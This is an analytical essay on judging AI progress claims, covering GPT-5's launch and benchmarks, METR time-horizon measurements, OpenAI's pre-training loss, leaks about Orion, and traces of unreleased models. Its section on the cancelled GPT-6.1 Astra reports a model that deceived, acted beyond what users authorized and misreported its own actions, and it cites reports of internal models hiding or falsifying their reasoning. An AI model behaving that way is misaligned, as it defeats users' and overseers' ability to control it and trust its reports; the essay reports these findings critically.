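An independent estimate came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which it predicts a model will succeed half the time. Length means the time a human expert needs, so it reflects the task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly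 in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity and have clear rules for success, so the time horizon doesn't carry over directly to ordinary office work.

OpenAI's own figures contradict the "expert in anything" claim. The company tested GPT-5 on professional tasks from more than 40 occupations, including law, logistics, sales and engineering. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 was comparable to or better than experts in "roughly half the cases". That was impressive for 2025, but experts did better in the other half. OpenAI nevertheless wrote in its announcement, much as Altman had said, that GPT-5 "puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands".

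### A bad first week

The router failed at launch, so a person who asked a difficult question could get an answer from the fast model and judge all of GPT-5 by it. Users couldn't easily go back to older models, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and others in ChatGPT without warning. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, usage limits and misleading graphs of the model's performance made the launch worse.

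Many of the angriest complaints were about losing GPT-4o. Roytburg described users who found GPT-5 colder and compared it to an "overworked secretary". One Reddit user wrote, "I literally lost my only friend overnight with no warning." OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to flatter people less. On test prompts designed to invite flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%, and OpenAI acknowledged that such reductions can make users less satisfied. This training probably caused some of the coldness. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option within days.

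At the dinner with reporters, Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout." The headline of Roytburg's article broadened this to an admission that OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch. Altman said the company had learned a lesson about changing a product all at once when it has hundreds of millions of users. He didn't say that the model was weak or that he had raised expectations too high. A chief executive can blame a rollout more easily than a product, but the broken router and the return of GPT-4o show that the rollout did go wrong.

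The backlash was mainly about the chatbot's personality and the removal of older models. None of Altman's hints concerned either, so even someone who interpreted them all correctly would have missed these causes.

### GPT-5 compared with GPT-4 and with o3

GPT-5 looks like a huge advance or a small one depending on which earlier model it is compared with. OpenAI's launch tables leave out the original GPT-4. The closest model in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) is GPT-4.1, a stronger successor from April 2025 that does not reason at length before answering. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 therefore probably understates the gain since GPT-4.

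| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 | Share of the gain that o3 had already delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 46.4% | 88.9% | 94.6% | 88% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 66.3% | 83.3% | 85.7% | 88% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 52.9% | 79.6% | 88.0% | 76% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5.4% | 20.2% | 24.8% | 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54.6% | 69.1% | 74.9% | 71% |

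The last column divides the gain from GPT-4.1 to o3 by the gain from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. On the AIME, for example, those gains were 42.5 and 48.2 points. The AIME score therefore doubled for someone who moved straight from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but rose by less than 6 points for someone who had been using o3.

The comparison with o3 is a little unfair to GPT-5 on tests where o3 already scored near the maximum. On the AIME, where o3 was only 11 points short of a perfect score, GPT-5 made about half as many errors. It improved much more on some other tasks. On a simulated customer-service test for a telecom company, GPT-5 scored 96.7%, up from o3's 58.2%, though on a similar test for an airline it scored 62.6%, down from 64.8%.

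GPT-5 looks worse on factual errors when compared with the older baseline. OpenAI advertised that GPT-5 with reasoning made about one-sixth as many factual errors as o3 on two public sets of questions. The detailed results below give the share of claims that were incorrect.

| Test | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 5.2% | 1.0% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.1% | 6.8% | 1.2% |
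| FActScore | 6.7% | 23.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-5 was far better than the reasoning model o3 on all three, but no better than GPT-4.1 on the first two. Because o3 had been unusually prone to these errors, a large part of the advertised improvement was a return to an earlier level.

Even perfectly steady progress would produce this gap between baselines. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, or about once every seven months. The 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 allow for 4.1 doublings:

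2^(29/7) ≈ 18

GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3, which at the same rate gives an increase of only about 1.4 times. Someone who expected a jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but compared GPT-5 with o3 would have been disappointed even if progress had not slowed.

This also helps in judging Altman's March 2024 forecast. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came out two years and five months after GPT-4. If progress means multiplying the time horizon at a steady rate, the second jump should have been somewhat smaller than the first but of the same kind, so his forecast was reasonable. But if progress means how surprised people are when they first use the model, the forecast was wrong for anyone who had already used o1 and o3.

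The name GPT-5 widened the gap between expectations and the model. Most users noticed the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, then waited more than two years for the next whole number. Meanwhile, OpenAI released its biggest advance in reasoning under the names o1 and o3. If it had called o3 "GPT-5" and the August model "GPT-5.1", the same technology would probably have disappointed fewer people. A version number is a marketing decision, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much a model has improved.

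### Inflated hints or overexcited readers

The case against OpenAI's leaders is that they repeatedly hinted at a very large advance without giving outsiders a way to test the claim. Altman expressed confidence about AGI, forecast another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and then promised an expert "in anything" on the same day OpenAI reported results equal to experts' in about half of cases. OpenAI employees had posted teasers that, as Nolan reported, some fans took as signs of AGI. Altman asked people to lower their expectations only after those rumors had gone viral, and he corrected the most extreme claim without tempering hopes for GPT-5. OpenAI's own numbering also gave people a reason to expect a dramatic change from a model called GPT-5.

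The other reading is that people heard more than OpenAI's leaders had said. Altman had said plainly in January that the company hadn't built AGI. Three days earlier, Noam Brown had complained about "vague AI hype" and said plenty of research problems remained unsolved. Some of the boldest claims came from outsiders such as the writer Gwern Branwen, who speculated that OpenAI might have "broken out" and that its later reasoning models would be able to automate AI research. Altman's February description of GPT-5 as a combined system was accurate and fairly modest. The finished model led most of the tests in OpenAI's announcement. Much of the anger was about GPT-4o and the router.

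The second reading explains the AGI rumors better, since Altman had directly denied them. The first is more convincing for GPT-5, because Altman made the comparisons with students and experts himself, and he knew that GPT-5 would be much less surprising after o3. A reader could have avoided both mistakes by relying on his product plans and almost entirely ignoring his metaphors.

### Did GPT-5 show that progress was stalling?

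GPT-5's improvement looked small mainly in comparison with o3, and one launch by one company is weak evidence about a whole field. Many people still saw the launch as confirming articles, already circulating by January 2025, that claimed progress at AI laboratories had stalled.

Measurements from 2025 didn't show a slowdown. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that time horizons grew that year at a rate consistent with the historical trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* put progress on software tasks on or somewhat above trend. It also includes the guess that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better pre-trained model, and cites some evidence that returns from pre-training were weakening.

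Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used a broader index of many benchmarks. It found that the best score on the index had grown almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before, and that the pace changed around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures, around the time that reasoning models arrived. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that gives models five attempts and no outside tools, kept rising at a steady rate.

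In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours. A doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes would have given only about 4 hours by then. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives its author's earlier forecast as 24 hours by the end of 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks of the start of the year. The article also warns against taking the 12 hours literally, because the test has few very long tasks and some of the human times are guesses, but even 6 hours would have been above the trend.

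#### Anthropic's pace

METR's most direct evidence about the pace of AI progress came in November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and had interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's conclusions but omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. GPT-5 launched during that earlier period, so the speed-up began soon after people had declared a stall.

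METR's estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main figure at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, as Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) also notes. But all of these figures are above 1, and a stall would produce one well below 1.

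Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) also dropped a qualification when it summarized METR's finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and its comparison period was 19 months rather than a year.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI helping with the research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread begun that year, later offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's had not, so Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 could be the same change arriving later. On that view, each company sped up once, and the industry as a whole is not moving four times as fast as before. This is a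 serious objection to METR's account of the cause, but it doesn't support the stalling theory, because it puts OpenAI's speed-up before GPT-5.

#### OpenAI's pre-training

The people who saw a stall were right about one thing. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pre-training loss (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). The measure shows how well a model predicts text before any post-training. As explained by Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a tester looks up the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

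loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a 60% chance has a loss of 0.51, so lower is better.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models on the same held-out sample of its own code. Working for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

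GPT-5 came out during a slow period for OpenAI's pre-training. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

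Pre-training loss cannot measure that kind of progress because it does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer stressed when he published his company's curve (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). For example, GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

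| Claim in August 2025 | Verdict |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pre-training has barely improved since GPT-4 | Largely true, apart from GPT-4.5 |
| The abilities of OpenAI's models have stopped improving | False |
| AI progress in general is stalling | False |
| Pre-training has reached its limit | False, given the results from 2026 |

The slow period may have had more to do with OpenAI than with the technology. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then caught up. This fits a remark by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that the model codenamed "Spud" brought together two years of research. If gw is right, the fast fall in 2026 was partly a one-time recovery, though METR's two lines alone aren't enough to tell that from a lasting acceleration. gw treated this as the default explanation but did not claim to have proved it.

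The curve may also contain measurement errors. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o. If the company didn't correct for this, longer tokens could have made the later models look worse at prediction than they were, and part of the flat stretch would not be real. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape was an artifact, and OpenAI acknowledged that its test sample was small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase called an artifact an unlikely but possible explanation.

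Broad capability indexes don't show the sharp break seen in OpenAI's loss. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model could then become much better at predicting the next token without an equally large gain on long tasks. METR's explanation is still a hypothesis, but the lack of a break in the indexes is a good reason not to conclude from a sevenfold faster fall in loss that AI is improving seven times faster.

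## Reading reports of delays, weak results and cancelled models

Journalists reported on the slow stretch in OpenAI's pre-training two years before the company published its loss figures. In late 2024, they wrote that a model codenamed Orion was late and had improved less than OpenAI hoped. They were mostly right about Orion, but many readers wrongly concluded that AI progress in general was coming to an end.

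Companies seldom leak bad news about their own products, so these reports usually come from employees, former employees or business partners. These sources can know a great deal, but unhappy employees are probably more willing to talk to reporters than contented ones. A test result also describes only one version of a model at one stage of training. To judge a report, a reader needs to know what the sources saw firsthand, which model they meant, and whether the conclusion goes beyond that model.

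### The December date and Altman's denial

On 24 October 2024, Kylie Robison of The Verge reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. Trusted partners would reportedly get it before ChatGPT users, and Microsoft was preparing to host it as early as November. Altman replied on X that this was "fake news out of control" and complained that the media would print "random fantasy" (The Decoder, 2024).

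Digital Trends pointed out that Altman had not named any errors in the story, although his comment sounds like a denial of all of it. A spokesperson was more specific, saying, "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year." The spokesperson added that OpenAI did plan to release "a lot of other great technology", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Says It Won't Release a Model Called Orion This Year*.

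The spokesperson's statement would be true if Orion didn't exist, if it was due in January, or if OpenAI had planned a December launch until the week before the statement. Geek News Central (2024) noted that it left "substantial wiggle room", because OpenAI could still release a less capable model by December, or its next major model might not be Orion.

| Part of The Verge's story | OpenAI's reply | What happened |
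|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a model codenamed Orion | "Random fantasy", with no specific correction | True |
| It will come out by December 2024 | No plans to release it that year | False (27 February 2025) |
| Partners will get it before ChatGPT users | No specific correction | False (developers and some ChatGPT subscribers got it on the same day) |

When Altman announced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, he said it was the model codenamed Orion, Fortune (2025) reported. Outsiders still can't tell whether The Verge's sources were wrong about the date or correctly described a plan that OpenAI later dropped.

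The spokesperson's specific denial was much stronger evidence against a December launch than the chief executive's insult, though neither was a reason to doubt that Orion existed. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader gave a December launch a 60% chance. If a chief executive insults 30% of correct stories and 40% of wrong ones, the insult lowers the estimate only to 53%. A company planning to launch within ten weeks would rarely issue a specific denial, because the launch would soon prove it false. If such a company did so 5% of the time, compared with 50% for a company with no such plan, the denial would lower the original 60% to 13%.

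### What insiders said about Orion

Two weeks later, The Information reported that the "basic building blocks" of AI products were improving more slowly. Employees who had tested Orion found it better than OpenAI's existing models, but said the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024) adds that Orion might not be reliably better at tasks such as coding. Because these employees had used the model, they could judge it much better than someone who had only heard about it.

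The stage of training matters for interpreting what they said. Staff told reporters that Orion had already matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but that the finished model was much less of an advance than they had expected, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. Matching GPT-4 so early sounds very promising, but the scaling laws that OpenAI relied on predict that most of the remaining training will bring modest gains. In simplified form, they state that

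L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the part of the model's prediction error that training can remove, C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Each doubling of compute therefore lowers the error by the same percentage.

GPT-4 used roughly 63 times as much compute as GPT-3, going by the estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²³ operations. A model that is a quarter of the way through its training has only a fourfold increase left. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the expected gain from the rest of the run is

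ln 4 / ln 63 ≈ 0.33

or about a third of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The calculation is rough, since developers also improve their data and methods between models, and a half-trained model usually scores a little below its potential. Still, a smaller jump than the previous one was what the scaling laws predicted, so on its own it couldn't show that they had failed.

In December, The Wall Street Journal gave better evidence of a real disappointment. People close to the project said that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, and that each time the model fell short of what researchers hoped for. The researchers knew how much compute they had used, so they could compare the results with a proper forecast. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, each run cost around half a billion dollars in computing, and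 Microsoft had expected the model around the middle of 2024.

OpenAI's researchers also felt that the public internet didn't contain enough varied, high-quality text, so the company was paying software engineers and mathematicians to write new material and explain their thinking. The Journal estimated that a thousand people each writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce a billion tokens. At about four tokens for every three words, they would need about 150 days. Matching the 13 trillion tokens that GPT-4 reportedly trained on would take them more than 5,000 years, so hand-written text could improve the training data but not replace text from the web.

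The name GPT-5 caused some confusion. The Journal's opening lines, which OODA Loop reproduces, described the project as "officially called GPT-5 and code-named Orion", but the Journal also reported that executives would decide largely by gut feeling whether the model was good enough for that name. OpenAI had reportedly not yet decided in October. It sold a different model as GPT-5 in August 2025, so someone who read "GPT-5 is behind schedule" and waited for that name would have compared the leaks with the wrong product.

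### How GPT-4.5 compared with the leaks

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" because it wasn't a reasoning model, and said talking to it felt like talking to "a thoughtful person". The scores below come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) and include those of o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had already released.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
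|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, so a headline saying it "barely" improved on its predecessors would be unfair. The gains in science and factual knowledge were large. But o3-mini did far better than GPT-4.5 in mathematics and on one of the two coding tests, and was much cheaper to run. People who compared GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o side by side preferred GPT-4.5's answers on only 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query.

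*OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that customers also had to pay 15 to 30 times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o. OpenAI wasn't sure it would keep offering the model to developers in the long term. METR tested an earlier version for a week, estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes, and placed it between GPT-4o and o1.

In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" and that it performed below o1, o3-mini and deep research on most tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI removed the line about the frontier within hours without explaining why, and Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* noted that it was missing from the updated card published with the launch post. The published scores still supported the line for mathematics and coding, but it was too harsh about factual knowledge.

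| Source | Claim about Orion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Information | Better than existing models, but a smaller jump than from GPT-3 to GPT-4 | Probably true |
| The Information | Perhaps not reliably better at coding | Mixed: better than GPT-4o on both tests, far behind o3-mini on one |
| *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* | Release expected in early 2025 | True |
| Wall Street Journal | Behind schedule | Probably true |
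| Wall Street Journal | About half a billion dollars per training run | Cannot be settled |
| Wall Street Journal | Officially called GPT-5 | False of the released model, but probably true of the original plan |

Two former employees supported the verdict on the original plan. They told Kahn that OpenAI had intended Orion to be GPT-5, but that the model never improved across the board as much as the name required.

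### From one model to the whole field

The leaked claims became broader as other people retold them. The Information had written that one type of progress appeared to be slowing. It also suggested that companies were turning to improvements after initial training, "potentially yielding a different type of scaling law". The Digital Insider's *OpenAI faces diminishing returns with latest AI model* kept that qualification. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* opened with the broader claim that language model development "seems to have hit a ceiling". In February 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus announced in *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall* that pure scaling, an approach he had long criticized, had failed.

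There was some evidence of a wider problem. Unnamed employees at Google said that the next version of Gemini was improving more slowly than expected, and Anthropic's schedule for Claude 3.5 Opus had slipped. Similar difficulties at three companies were better evidence than difficulties at one, but all three cases involved large models whose gains came mainly from pre-training. They were therefore weak evidence about reasoning models such as o1-preview, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

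Company leaders' remarks about a general slowdown were weak evidence because each speaker had an interest in the answer. Altman rejected the idea, writing, "There is no wall." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he saw no evidence of leveling off, but added that progress could stop at any time. Both needed investors to keep paying for larger models. Ilya Sutskever, by then a competitor, said the field was leaving the "age of scaling" and returning to one of discovery, which suited his new company's plan to find another approach.

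An OpenAI employee who posts as Adam.GPT gave a more useful reply on 10 November 2024, in a post quoted by Marketing AI Institute. He argued that there were now two ways to scale, by using more computing power in training or while the model answers, and that the traditional way still worked. He too had an interest in defending his employer, but his claim was specific enough to test.

He was right about the new kind of scaling. The speed-up that Epoch AI measured began around April 2024, seven months before the stories about Orion. The insiders accurately described a disappointing project, but the field was moving faster.

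Evidence about the traditional kind took two more years to appear. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its main test was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a later model, which reached about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean the models typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The loss fell almost twice as much after GPT-4 as it had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though the later drop took about three years.

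These figures refute the claim that pre-training had reached a ceiling in 2024. They don't entirely refute Marcus's narrower claim about pure scaling, meaning larger models and datasets without better methods. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of the later models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from more computing power rather than better methods.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

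On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, and the company confirmed it the same day. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the record. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

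According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) relied on a separate New York Times article. Although two newspapers reported the cancellation, both had spoken to Jain, so OpenAI was the only source for the reasons behind it.

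That source had mixed interests. Admitting that a new model is deceptive is embarrassing, which makes the admission more credible. But a company also gains from looking careful, and nobody outside it could check whether other problems, such as high running costs, contributed to the decision. The cancellation is therefore about as certain as such reports get, but the explanation is only probably complete.

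Some headlines went further than the details supported. Jain said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what users had authorized and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) presented these results as a list of misdeeds. Jain's comparison doesn't show how often the model misbehaved.

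The two Astra models were also easy to confuse. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported that OpenAI was holding back a model called Astra because of its cybersecurity capabilities. That was almost certainly GPT-6 Astra, which came out four weeks later. Someone who read both stories could have thought that OpenAI had delayed and then abandoned a single model, when it had released GPT-6 Astra and cancelled its successor.

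A developer can cancel a release and keep the model. *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception* (Davis, 2026), a short summary of the Journal's story, reports that OpenAI intended to keep using the same base model for research. A base model is the result of pre-training, and a developer can post-train it again in a different way. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. It may share that base model, which would help explain how OpenAI replaced the cancelled version so quickly.

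Some early users complained that the replacement checked back with them too often. Willison quoted the developer Theo Browne, who had asked it to make a new video game level. Two hours in, it stopped to ask him about the names of two video files that he had no way of understanding. OpenAI may have trained the new model to check back more often after GPT-6.1 Astra did so too rarely, but one person's experience is weak evidence for that.

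The news made it nearly certain that GPT-6.1 Astra would not come out in October. But it should have only moderately lowered forecasters' confidence that OpenAI would release a new flagship model in 2026, since OpenAI had released several models that year and still had a strong reason to release another.

### A claim that is still open

A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Axios published a much broader warning. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources "familiar with the internal debates".

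Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, but people familiar with a debate have not necessarily tested the model. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and those inside are not a random sample, since worried employees have more reason to talk. The sources can establish that there is a disagreement and what the arguments are, but not what share of the staff is on each side.

The sources also disagreed with each other. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. One version of Axios's headline described the models as "too powerful to ever release", which is a stronger claim than the sources who expected a solution were making.

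Neither company denied the story. OpenAI's spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. These replies fit the sources' account, but they don't confirm that any particular model is too dangerous to release. Anthropic had gone public five days earlier, and a story about models too powerful to sell can excite investors as well as worry them.

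The claims in the article need different kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Who could know | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones | Researchers who use them | Published results, which already support it |
| The models are difficult or impossible to control in internal tests | Staff who run the tests | A detailed report by outside evaluators with access to the same models |
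| The most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it | Staff who read the transcripts | Published transcripts, with the rate at which this happens |
| Many employees think the models are unsafe to release | Nobody, without asking a large share of the staff | An anonymous staff survey, or an open letter with hundreds of names |
| Executives will put profits before safety | The executives, and perhaps their close colleagues | Internal records of a release decision, for example from a court case |
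| The companies will keep their strongest models to themselves | Executives, if they have decided | A release, or the lack of one, by a fixed date |

The first claim has the best support. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. The worry about control also has some support from a named source. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", though he was describing the pace of the whole field, not the test results of one model.

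A workable test of the last claim would be whether, by the end of 2027, either company offers ordinary paying customers a model at least as capable in mathematics as the version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis. If so, the prediction that such models will stay internal is false. The employees' safety concern could still be correct, because a release shows only that executives were willing to sell the model.

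## Reading traces in websites, software and anonymous tests

Companies have to prepare web pages, price lists and software before they launch a model, and outsiders sometimes find the model's name in them without an employee's help. At the start of November 2026, people found "Mythos 5.5" in the code of Anthropic's website and "gpt-6.2-astra" in the usage records of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Both companies released new flagship models within three weeks. OpenAI's model had the same name that people had found, but Anthropic numbered its model 5.2 instead of 5.5.

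A careful reader can save a trace like this, check whether other people can reproduce it, list explanations other than an imminent launch, and then claim only what the trace establishes.

### What people found

Anthropic sells its strongest public model in two versions. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

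Late on 1 November, the technology blogger kimmonismus posted on X that the code of Anthropic's Mythos page contained the name Mythos 5.5. *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the name was in a hidden main heading and in the text descriptions of images. A developer counted six uses of the name, although the page's main text still described Mythos 5.1. A third user then reported that Anthropic had removed the name.

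An older trace then resurfaced. LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program use models from many companies, includes a price list. On 13 October, its prices for Microsoft's Azure cloud service had included an entry for "claude-fable-5-5". Someone later removed this entry too, but a separate catalog for the software MLflow still had a copy. The entry listed prices per million tokens of $10 for input, $50 for output and $0.25 for cached input, which is text the service has stored from an earlier request. It also listed a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens.

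GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on a page where users of OpenAI's Codex can see how much they have used each model. TestingCatalog, a site that tracks unreleased AI features, reported separate entries for the model from 31 October, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI GPT 6.2 Astra疑似灰测* (2026). In one widely shared screenshot, the new model accounted for 19.8% of an account's use and GPT-6 Astra for about 80%. The menu where users choose a model still showed GPT-6 Astra.

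### Checking that a trace is real

A screenshot of page code is weak evidence by itself because anyone can edit their own copy of a web page in a browser and screenshot the result. A saved copy of the whole page, with its address and the time, is better, and a copy in a public web archive is better still because the person making the claim doesn't control it. Readers also have to check quickly. "Mythos 5.5" had apparently disappeared from the live page by the next morning, so people who heard about it later could not see it there. Open-source projects such as LiteLLM are easier to check later because their public history records who made each change and when, even after someone deletes an entry.

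Several people reported seeing "Mythos 5.5" on the same page. Their reports make a forgery unlikely, but they confirm only that the name appeared there. They don't make a launch more likely than one reliable report would.

The Codex trace was easier to confirm because users could check their own accounts. By 3 November many had reported it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 下一代 GPT-6.2 Astra 正灰度测试，Codex 用量统计中已单独列出* (2026). The day before, 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测* (2026) argued that so many matching reports ruled out a simple display error. This is slightly overstated, because a labeling mistake on OpenAI's servers could also have reached many users. The reports do make a forged screenshot or a fault on one person's computer very unlikely.

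Developers suspected an A/B test, in which a company sends some requests to a new version and compares its results with those of the old one. The share of requests that went to the new model differed between accounts, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

A usage record can also name an unexpected model for ordinary reasons. *Anthropic Opus 5.5 Cuts Price but Silently Reroutes Agents* (Blake, 2026) describes how Anthropic's safety filters pass some requests for its Opus 5.5 model to the older Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. The reply includes the name of the model that answered, but developers can easily miss it. The Codex entry was still remarkable because OpenAI had never released a model with that name.

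Some traces are too weak to support any conclusion. On 3 November, an account called LuminaBench claimed that "rc-ada-or-vm" and "rc-ada-sh-vm" had briefly appeared in OpenAI's list of models for developers. People guessed that "rc" meant "release candidate", a version that a company will release if it finds no more problems. 凤凰网 pointed out that nothing connected these names to GPT-6.2 Astra. The names are worth saving in case a later document explains them.

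### Where the number 5.5 could have come from

"Mythos 5.5" was almost certainly on Anthropic's site, but that doesn't explain why. No public source has settled the question.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic planned to call the November model 5.5 and changed the number | The name was on its own site eight days before the launch | No source reports a change of name |
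| 5.5 is a later model | Anthropic removed the name but never said it was a mistake | No release by 5 December, though that is only five weeks |
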